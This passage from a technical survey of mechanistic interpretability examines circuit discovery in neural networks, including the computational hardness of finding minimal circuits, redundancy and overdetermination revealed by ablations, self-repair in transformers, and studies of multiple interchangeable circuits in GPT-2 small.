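A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons each, and one output has 40 connections, and therefore about 1.1 trillion subsets of connections. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take almost 13 days. Each additional connection doubles the time.

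Adolfi and colleagues show that no search method is likely to be fast on every network, even if it avoids testing every set. They consider sub-circuits that reproduce the network's output in isolation. Their main results depend on whether the sub-circuit must match the network on one known input or on all possible inputs.

| Task | One known input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sub-circuit with at most a given number of neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
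| Count the working sub-circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sub-circuit of any size | efficient | open |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, even when finding one is slow. Here, checking means running the sub-circuit on the known input. The version for all inputs is harder because even checking is difficult, since it requires showing that no input produces a disagreement. The class Σ₂ᵖ covers problems of this form, "there is a sub-circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match". The class #P covers the corresponding counting problems, which are at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

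These results also hold for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer, whether that means a sub-circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time when the damage is small, often return something useful because they solve the easier quasi-minimal problem.

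The hardness results concern the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues say they should not discourage attempts to interpret networks. The structure of trained networks might make the search easier, although the experiments they review suggest that it doesn't. Because the one-input version is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem and use the well-developed software for such problems.

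Hadad and colleagues offer another shortcut for cases where adding parts never breaks a working sub-circuit. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that any sub-circuit containing none of the group fails. The smallest working sub-circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the XOR network whose OR copies have weights 12 and 8, the copy with weight 12 forms a blocking set alone, and so does the AND neuron. These two parts make up the smallest working sub-circuit. The method can avoid many tests when the blocking sets are small, but it does not apply when parts cancel one another, as in the toy model that combined six components by XOR.

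A third approach is to test every subset of a small group of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking whether a network withstands the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group is manageable if the group is small, however large the rest of the network is. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all of them for selected groups in small language models. This kind of search covers every possible circuit within the chosen group but misses any that use neurons outside it.

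### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues argue that people may not need a unique explanation of a network to predict or control it, but that having several is a problem for understanding it, because accepting one gives no reason to reject the others. They suggest stricter criteria as one remedy, but also consider the possibility that several valid theories will always coexist, as they do in some sciences.

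*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. It rejects the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition. On the pluralist view, a decomposition is good if it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and no level of description is more real than the others.

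The 85 sub-circuits are compatible with pluralism if each is claimed only to be sufficient for computing XOR, since all 85 can be sufficient at once. At most one of them could be the exact set of connections the network uses to compute XOR. The incompatible algorithms are harder to reconcile with pluralism because they assign different roles to the same neurons at the same level of description.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) responds to Méloux and colleagues by comparing groups of circuits instead of individual circuits. Each group contains all the circuits that implement one interpretation, and two interpretations count as equivalent when their groups are approximately the same. A researcher can then ask whether two networks work the same way without first choosing one circuit from each.

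The 85 sub-circuits make the same predictions on the four binary inputs but can differ on other inputs, as #44 and #47 did.

Changing one effective set of neurons may be enough to change an answer, but deleting neurons may not disable a behaviour if any working sub-circuit stays intact. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons necessary if it shares at least one neuron with every working sub-circuit, and they show that finding a small necessary set is also NP-hard. In the hand-built network with three XOR copies of weight 20, deleting any two copies changes none of the four answers. Deleting all three disables XOR, and so does deleting the single OR neuron that feeds them.

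## What does deleting a neuron show when another can do its work?

Deleting any one of the three XOR copies in the hand-built network changes none of the four answers, but deleting all three disables XOR. Deleting one copy therefore shows only that the network can do without it while the other two remain. It doesn't show that the copy is unused, because the copy may still contribute to every answer.

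A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if deleting the whole set breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when every other neuron in the group under study is deleted. Deleting one neuron from an intact network tests only whether that neuron is necessary by itself.

### Two causes of one effect

Philosophers face the same problem with everyday causes. On David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The breaking doesn't depend on either throw, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Yet it would be odd to say that neither of them broke it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is sufficient. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle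 before Billy's can hit it. Her throw clearly caused the breaking, but the breaking still doesn't depend on it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research inherits the problem, because most of its causal tests change one component and measure the output. Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both output 1 and feed a sigmoid neuron that computes σ(10A₁ + 10A₂ − 5), which is almost exactly 1. Deleting either input lowers this output by 0.007, but deleting both lowers it by 0.993. A researcher testing one neuron at a time and ignoring effects below 0.01 would discard both inputs.

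Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of a model's components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. One could also accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable. Mueller answers that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions towards those kinds.

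Preemption can hide even a neuron that does all the work. Let s be the output of an earlier OR neuron, and let

- P = s
- B = ReLU(s − P)
- logit = 2P + 2B − 4·AND − 1

In the intact network, B outputs zero on all four inputs, because P always cancels s. If we delete P, B outputs what P did, and no logit changes. Deleting only B doesn't change the logits either, but deleting both makes the network wrong on the mixed inputs. Single deletions therefore give the same result for P, which supplies the whole contribution, and B, which supplies none. If we classified neurons by how often they fire, we would call B dead, although it takes over when P is deleted.

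Deleting P doesn't change the answer, because B compensates for it completely. Mueller expects a simple deletion to reveal the first cause and miss only the backup, which is true when the backup compensates partially. Recording the other neurons as well as the answer would reveal P's effect, since deleting P switches B on. Mueller recommends keeping components that affect other components, even if they have no measurable effect on the output.

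### The duplicated OR neurons under each test

The split OR network from the XOR experiments shows how much the choice of test matters. Its logit is OR₁ + OR₂ − 4·AND plus a bias of −0.5 or −1.5, where OR₁ and OR₂ are the two copies of OR. The table gives the logit on the mixed inputs, where it must be positive. The answers on (0, 0) and (1, 1) stay correct throughout.

| Test | Bias −0.5 | Bias −1.5 |
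|---|---|---|
| Intact network | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Delete one copy | +0.5, correct | −0.5, wrong |
| Delete both copies | −0.5, wrong | −1.5, wrong |
| Delete both, then restore one (sufficiency) | +0.5, correct | −0.5, wrong |
| Delete one and double the other's weight (compensated removal) | +1.5, correct | +0.5, correct |

With a bias of −0.5, either copy is sufficient alongside the AND neuron, so the correct answer is overdetermined. Neither copy is necessary on its own, but at least one must remain. With a bias of −1.5, both copies are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

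In a group of two copies, deleting one gives the same logits as deleting both and restoring one, because a single copy remains either way. One member is therefore sufficient exactly when the other is unnecessary. The tests differ in larger groups, where deleting one member leaves at least two in place but restoring one leaves only that one.

Compensated removal gives the same result in both columns because it tests whether the remaining neurons can supply what the deleted one computed, and the other copy always can. The result therefore doesn't show whether the trained network's output depends on the deleted copy. If both copies are deleted, no adjustment of the output weights helps, because the AND neuron outputs zero on both (0, 0) and the mixed inputs.

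### Shared credit hides the difference

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit among parts that work together. The method adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each part improves the result when it arrives. Let v be 1 if the network classifies all four inputs correctly and 0 otherwise. For two copies, the credit of the first is

½·[v(first alone) − v(neither)] + ½·[v(both) − v(second alone)].

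With a bias of −0.5, the first copy added makes the network work and the second changes nothing, so each copy's credit, averaged over the two orders, is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½. With a bias of −1.5, the first copy changes nothing and the second makes the network work, so the average is ½·0 + ½·1 = ½. Each copy therefore gets the same credit in both networks, although only the network with a bias of −0.5 still works after losing a copy.

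The averaging also gives credit to parts that add nothing once all the others are present. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃. They propose replacing the average with the minimum, so that a part scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one context.

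The minimum doesn't separate the two OR networks either. Each copy adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its minimum is 0 whether it is redundant or necessary. The method assumes that a part that adds nothing to a set also adds nothing to any larger set. This assumption fails in the network with a bias of −1.5, where a copy adds 0 alone but 1 once the other copy is present.

An interaction score does separate them. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) calculate it by taking the damage from deleting a pair, subtracting the damage from deleting each member alone, and adding any damage present before deletion. If a wrong answer counts as damage of 1, the OR pair scores 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 with a bias of −0.5 and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 with a bias of −1.5. A positive score means the members can cover for each other, and a negative score means losing one already causes much of the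 damage of losing both.

Mahdavi and colleagues apply the score to simulated circuits of fly neurons, not to trained networks. In a simulation of walking, a published circuit keeps 148 of 4,604 neurons. Deleting any one of its three interneurons (neurons that are neither inputs nor outputs) destroyed the walking rhythm as thoroughly as deleting all three, and one pair scored −0.89. But whether a neuron is necessary depends on which others remain. Deleting one of the three caused an average loss of 0.912 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell to 0.078 when the researchers restored a particular neuron that the circuit had left out.

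### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

The same distinction applies to connections inside language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways several components can feed one receiver. In an AND arrangement, the receiver affects the output only if every incoming connection is intact. In an OR arrangement, any one connection is enough. In an ADDER arrangement, each connection contributes its own share.

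A researcher can look for these connections by noising, which copies one component's corrupted activity into a clean run, or by denoising, which copies its clean activity into a corrupted run. Noising one connection disables an AND but not an OR, and denoising one restores an OR but not an AND. An ADDER responds to both. For one example of each arrangement in GPT-2 small, the table shows how far the receiver shifts the model's predicted probabilities on the two-names task.

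| Arrangement | Both connections intact | One cut | Both cut | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 | noising |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | denoising |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 | both |

The OR example closely resembles the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet found in large models. The two OR neurons in the XOR network can fit all three descriptions, depending on the weights and on what the researcher measures. They form an OR in terms of classifications when the bias is −0.5, and an AND when it is −1.5. They form an ADDER in terms of the logit in both networks, because each copy always contributes 1.

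Most automatic searches use noising, and what they recover from an OR depends on the search method. A greedy search cuts the first connection and leaves it cut because removing it has no effect. The second connection is now essential, so the search keeps it. If the search tested them in the reverse order, it would keep the other one. Searches that estimate every effect from gradients find neither, because they evaluate each connection while the other is still active.

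If connections form an AND, a circuit needs all of them to reproduce the behaviour, and cutting any one disables it. If they form an OR, one connection is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so disabling it requires cutting them all. A circuit found by noising can therefore work well in isolation, yet deleting it from the model may leave the behaviour largely intact.

Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting circuits of 5,000 connections from GPT-2 small and measuring how accurately the rest of the model completed the two-names task. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model uses.

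| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Gradient estimates | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Learned selection | 21% | 11% | 11% |

Most of the improvement came from denoising. But circuits found by denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those found by noising, while circuits found by combining the two did about as well. Combining the procedures at most doubles the computation a search needs. It also made the results more stable, since circuits from different random seeds differed in fewer connections.

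The labels are less certain than the improvement. Chen and colleagues compare the two lists of connections, and ADDER connections are mislabelled if one list is much longer than the other, so they make the lists equally long. They also acknowledge other arrangements, such as XOR. If a receiver computes the XOR of two active components, deleting either one changes its output, and so does restoring either one after deleting both. The pair would look like an ADDER, although deleting both changes nothing.

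Both procedures can also miss a whole group when a researcher changes one copy at a time and checks only the network's answers. In the hand-built network with three XOR copies of weight 7, any two copies are enough for correct answers, but one is not. Deleting one copy from the intact network therefore leaves the answers correct, and restoring one copy after deleting all three leaves them wrong.

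### Parts that matter only after others are gone

*Interpretability in the Wild*, the study of the two-names task, uses a criterion that can detect such groups. A part v of a circuit C counts if there is some set K of other parts such that deleting v matters once K is gone. With F for the circuit's average preference for the correct name over the wrong one, the score is

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

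For an OR copy in the network with a bias of −0.5, K is the other copy. For each of the three XOR copies of weight 7, K is either of the other two. A neuron with zero outgoing weight fails for every K.

*Interpretability in the Wild* tests whether removing each attention head in its proposed GPT-2 small circuit changes the score once some set K of the circuit's other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's score. For most heads, a suitable K was the rest of the heads with the same role, but some heads needed a more careful choice. The criterion is lenient because one suitable K is enough. It rules out parts that never matter, but a part can pass because of an effect that appears only when other parts have been removed.

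Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of actual causation has a similar structure. C is a cause of E if both happened, no part of C is superfluous, and changing C would have prevented E under some permitted setting of the other variables. Versions of the theory differ in which settings they permit. The earlier ones allow other variables to take values they did not actually have, provided C would still have produced E. When two rocks hit at the same time, these versions count each throw as a cause. Halpern's later version only allows other variables to be held at their actual values, and it counts the two throws together as the cause.

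Freezing variables also distinguishes P from its backup, B. If B is held at its actual output of zero, deleting P makes the logit negative on the mixed inputs, so P is a cause of the correct answer. B is not a cause, because its output was already zero. The minimality criterion counts both, since each matters once the other is deleted. The table compares the tests, using classifications and Halpern's later version of the theory.

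| Neuron | Deleting it alone matters | It matters after some other deletion | It is an actual cause of the answer on mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR copy, bias −1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| OR copy, bias −0.5 | no | yes | only together with the other copy |
| P | no | yes | yes |
| B, the backup for P | no | yes | no |
| Neuron with zero outgoing weight | no | no | no |

*Interpretability in the Wild* traces the circuit with a related technique, path patching. It changes what one head sends directly to the output while holding the other heads' activity fixed, so backup heads cannot compensate and mask the effect.

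### A statistical test for unnecessary connections

An effect of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect an irrelevant part would have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supply such a comparison with a test in three steps:

1. Delete one connection from the circuit and measure the average change in the task score.
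2. Add a random path to the original circuit, delete one of the new connections and measure the change again. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Call the original connection unnecessary if the results rule out that its effect exceeds more than 90% of the random ones.

The test assumes that the random paths are irrelevant to the task. Two circuits built into models by hand passed, as did two from small trained models. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed. One is the two-names circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the two-names circuit and about 50% in the year circuit without making either a worse match for the model.

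The two-names circuit meets its discoverers' criterion and fails this one, but the results don't contradict each other. The discoverers tested heads and allowed other deletions first. Shi and colleagues tested connections and deleted each one with the rest of the circuit in place, so a connection with a good substitute looks unnecessary. Both OR copies in the network with a bias of −0.5 would fail such a test if the score were classification accuracy. The discoverers deliberately included backup heads in the two-names circuit, so some failures of this kind are likely. The fact that 20% of the connections can be deleted together is stronger evidence that the circuit is larger than it needs to be, although some of the deleted connections could still be substitutes for ones that remain.

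### Joint deletions in Geneformer

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared single and joint deletions of sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons, in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov deleted all 4,065 regularly active features in one layer, one at a time, and measured the changes in three later layers. All but eight had an effect above the threshold. Each test used just 20 cells, which limits its precision.

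Kendiukhov jointly deleted only some of the possible groups, covering 20 pairs in an earlier study and eight triplets in this one. For each group, Kendiukhov divided the effect of deleting all the members together by the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The median ratio was 0.74 for the pairs, and the average was 0.59 for the seven triplets whose members belonged to the same biological pathway.

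AND arrangements produce ratios below 1 and backups produce ratios above 1, as the OR copies show. With a bias of −1.5, both copies are necessary. Deleting both does damage of 1 and the individual damages add up to 2, so the ratio is 0.5. With a bias of −0.5, either copy can replace the other, so the individual damages are zero and the ratio is infinite. Kendiukhov interprets ratios below 1 as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logic gates that require several features at once, but these examples suggest a different reading.

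The ratio also falls when one feature acts only through another. Deleting either one then does the same damage as deleting both, so the ratio is again 0.5. This could have happened in Geneformer, because the features in each triplet came from three different layers.

The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 is not evidence of any special interaction among three features, because the overlap between pairs predicts a ratio even lower than the one observed. Pairs within the same-pathway triplets had an average ratio of 0.75. If each feature has an effect of 1, a pair has an effect of 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the sum. A triplet contains three pairs, so its expected effect falls from 3 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.50.

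The joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. This suggests that features rarely hid each other's effects completely in these eight triplets, but the triplets are a tiny sample of the possible groups.

### The cost of deleting groups

A network with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of groups of size k grows roughly like nᵏ/k!. The table estimates how long deleting larger groups would take at the speed of Kendiukhov's single deletions, which took 17.7 hours on one laptop's graphics processor.

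| Features deleted together | Number of tests | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,065 | 17.7 hours |
| 2 | 8.3 million | about 4 years |
| 3 | 11.2 billion | about 5,600 years |

More processors would make the pairs manageable, but testing every possible subset would take 2⁴⁰⁶⁵ deletions.

Preemption is easier to find than overdetermination. As Mueller points out, a researcher can delete the components already found and check which others now affect the output. With overdetermination, there may be no such component to start from. Sampling pairs at random is unlikely to help in a large network. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried 24 random pairs in the walking simulation, every interaction score was exactly zero.

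Deleting neurons in large blocks worked better. If the behaviour survives, the whole block can stay deleted. If it doesn't, the search splits the block and tests the parts. When only k of n neurons are necessary and every failed block contains one of them, this takes on the order of k·log n tests. In five of seven runs on the walking simulation, the search reached a circuit as small as the published one after 66 to 97 tests.

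When neurons are redundant, two blocks can each be safe to delete alone but not together. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore also test deleting both, which can reveal the redundancy. In small artificial systems, the combined deletion always passed this test when the neurons' effects simply added up, but failed it 73% of the time when the system contained a redundant pair.

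## Do language models contain interchangeable circuits?

Language models have far too many components to test every combination, so researchers look for redundancy by deleting a component and checking whether others compensate, or by searching for a task's circuit several times and comparing the results. Both methods have found apparent substitutes, but researchers disagree about whether these are separate mechanisms or artifacts of the tests.

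The models in these studies are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of neurons called an MLP. Every head and MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The final stream determines a logit for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can treat each earlier component's share of a later component's input as a separate connection and cut it. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and about 32,500 such connections.

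The usual test case is the two-names task, formally called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", and the model should continue with "Justin", the name that appears only once.

### Backup heads and self-repair

"Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper that described the two-names circuit, called the heads that took over the copying "backup name movers". It also reported negative name movers, which work against the correct name and had a weaker effect once the usual copying heads were gone. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed similar compensation after deleting whole layers of another model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect.

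Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured compensation on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the head was deleted.

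One cause involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If L is the original logit and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, then with nothing else changing,

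change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·L + (S/S′)·ΔD.

Suppose L is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S is 2% larger than S′. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 0.30 offsets more than half of the 0.51 drop even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda trace another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components have added to the residual stream. These neurons erase less when a head's output is missing. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

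### Counterweights that are always active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components push against the correct answer even in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from an earlier component. They call these components counterweights. Deleting the earlier component makes the counterweights push less, which looks like repair.

The researchers asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They moved the core's activity in steps from its normal value towards its value on the partner statement, instead of deleting the core. The dose λ is +1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's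 value.

At each dose λ, they measured the contribution E of later units (neurons and similar small parts of heads and MLPs) to the correct verdict. For 68 of the 81 units, E changed reliably with the dose and was roughly linear, E = c + γλ. The slope γ was negative for 52 of these units, the counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which pass on the core's signal.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the margin of the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 with the core at the halfway point (λ = 0), but raises it by 0.40 with the core at the partner's value (λ = −1). Someone who compared only the intact and damaged models could easily mistake this neuron for a backup that had switched on.

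Ordinary ablation also applies different doses to different prompts. Suppose a core neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the output to zero applies a dose of −1.5 to the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +1.5 to the false one, which strengthens the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two-names task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name-copying heads as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The 2022 study had called five of these seven backups, and their slopes were between −0.02 and −0.13. Head 7 of layer 10, a negative name mover that suppresses words the model is about to predict, had the steepest slope, −0.89.

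A negative slope does not prove that a head opposed the answer before the deletion. In the earlier toy network, neuron B outputs zero until neuron P is deleted. If we vary P's activity in the same way, B's contribution is E = 1 − λ, which has a negative slope but is zero in the intact model, where λ = 1. To tell a counterweight from a silent backup, we need both the slope and the contribution in the intact model. For the Gemma neuron, that contribution is clearly negative.

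The straight line is also only an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues found that a curve predicted the results better at doses between the fitted ones, and that the response levelled off beyond λ = −1. They chose the 81 units for outputs that favour or suppress words such as "truth" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. They tested the four larger models on only one task.

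### How search methods choose a circuit

As with the OR arrangements, which of several substitutes ends up in a circuit depends on the search method. Four methods are common:

- ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces what a connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and leaves the connection cut if the model's output changes by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, then keeps a fixed number of the highest scorers.
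- Edge Pruning gives each connection an adjustable switch and trains the switches to preserve the model's behaviour with few connections. The cut connections carry corrupted or average values.
- DiscoGP also trains switches, but its cut connections carry zero, so the circuit has to work without help from the rest of the model. It also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests whether such searches find the only circuit for a task. The researchers ran DiscoGP on GPT-2 small, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. On the two-names task, the two runs produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both circuits chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit.

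Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is small but roughly twice what chance would produce. The circuits also used many of the same components (heads and MLPs), with an overlap of 64%. They differed mainly in which connections they kept between those components.

Results on eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and code documentation, were similar, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. Without the penalty, two-names circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. The penalty therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between the circuits.

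### Eleven connections in every circuit

The researchers then used the penalty to search for 20 two-names circuits. The circuits averaged about 929 connections, and 7,382 different connections appeared in at least one of them. Only 11 appeared in all 20. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats this small intersection as evidence against a common core.

But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 shared connections also remained despite a penalty designed to discourage reuse, and on their own they gave the correct name more than 90% of the time. On balance, this evidence supports a small shared core.

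By testing smaller subsets of the 11, the researchers found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time:

input → first MLP → head 7 of layer 10 → output.

This appears to be the same head that Ahmad and colleagues found to be the strongest counterweight. It normally works against the correct name, but the zero ablation may explain why it produces that name here. The chain supplies only the content that the head copies, not the inputs it uses to choose where to attend. With those inputs set to zero, the head attends equally to every earlier token. If it lowers the logit of each word it finds, it lowers the repeated name's logit twice and the correct name's only once, which leaves the correct name with the higher logit.

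If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task by a shortcut that the intact model may not use. A circuit can give the right answers in isolation even if the model normally produces them another way.

The researchers concluded that the three core connections are essential only when prompts with the two name orders are combined. On the combined prompts, removing these connections from the discovered circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers excluded them from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers split the prompts by name order, DiscoGP found sparse working circuits without the three connections.

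However, splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The correct name is always the first one mentioned in one group and the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. Circuits that avoid the core in this setting may not be alternative circuits for the original task.

### Why cutting one link has no effect

The researchers also cut the three connections in the full model and left everything else in place.

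| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

In the full model, cutting one of these connections does almost nothing, but cutting a second is disastrous. If the connections mattered only as links in a chain, the first cut would disable the chain and the second would make no further difference. The observed pattern looks more like the hand-built network with three parallel XOR copies of weight 7, which worked with any two copies but failed with one.

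The connections must therefore affect the answer in other ways. The first MLP supplies many later components, and head 7 of layer 10 feeds components in the layers above it. Each cut might reduce the margin by a different route, so that one cut leaves it positive but two make it negative. But it is surprising that cutting any two of the connections gives almost the same accuracy, because the three have such different roles. Measuring changes in the logits could show whether the damage adds up in this way.

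An accuracy of 31% is also below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. The damaged model ranks the wrong name above the right one more often than not, so it has not simply lost the information it needs.

### The subset-sum argument

The mathematical argument for many circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* assumes that each connection adds its own amount to the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. It then counts circuits:

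1. Take all circuits with s connections, and record each circuit's effect on the difference between the two names' logits for each of D prompts.
2. If no connection changes a difference by more than B, each effect lies between −sB and sB. Rounding to steps of size δ leaves at most about (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ possible lists of effects.
3. If there are more circuits than lists, at least two circuits must have the same rounded list. Their effects then differ by at most δ on every prompt.
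4. If the margins are large enough compared with δ, differences this small cannot change any answer.

There are about 10¹⁹³⁷ ways to choose 1,000 connections from 32,500. With B = 0.1 and δ = 1, each prompt has at most 201 possible values, so at least two of these choices must match on every prompt in a set of up to 841.

The two circuits might still share almost all their connections. The count guarantees a pair with little overlap only when the average number of circuits per list exceeds the number that can overlap heavily with any one circuit. In this example, it guarantees an overlap of 5% or less for at most about nine prompts. Such pairs may exist for larger datasets, but the count doesn't prove it.

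Circuits can match each other without matching the full model. The proof assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the model's, but the counting does not establish this. The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful, because the discovered circuits cut about 97% of the connections. The argument makes multiple circuits plausible, but the evidence that GPT-2 contains them has to come from experiments.

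### A stricter standard brings the circuits closer

The main experiments use zero ablation and judge circuits by accuracy, both of which make different circuits easier to find. Zero ablation puts the remaining components in conditions that never occur in normal use, as the three-connection circuit illustrates. Accuracy is a lenient standard because a circuit passes if it ranks the correct name above the other, whatever it does to the rest of the output.

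The researchers' own test of Edge Pruning on the two-names task shows how much the standard matters. They ran it with two training goals, choosing the correct name or matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| | Choose the correct name | Match the full output |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of connections | 320 | 499 |
| Connections common to all runs | 35 | 226 |
| Lowest overlap between two runs | 0.064 | 0.340 |
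| Average accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% |

Under the stricter goal, about 45% of an average circuit appeared in every run. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes the increase to connections that preserve the general output but are not specific to the task. That may be true of some of these connections, but the result also fits the counting argument, since a circuit is far less likely to match about 50,000 logits per prompt by coincidence than to match one difference.

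ACDC, which also uses the stricter goal of comparing full outputs, found different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. With corrupted values on the cut connections, its circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run. The order of heads within a layer has no meaning in the model, so this variation comes from the search.

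### How much does the search itself vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual two-names prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, which is approximate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

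A search has to average these scores over a dataset, so the choice of prompts affects which connections pass the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new prompts of the same kind instead.

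The search settings made an even larger difference. In one Llama model, seven versions of the method produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.07 on the two-names task and 0.09 on a task about completing years.

These figures are weak evidence for interchangeable circuits, because many of the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce it are not substitutes for each other. The Llama circuits for the two-names task had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. The study does show that a single search cannot establish which connections matter, and Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled.

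### Different connections, similar function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In their main task, which was copying, the input was five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. There were five conditions: four used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth used a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

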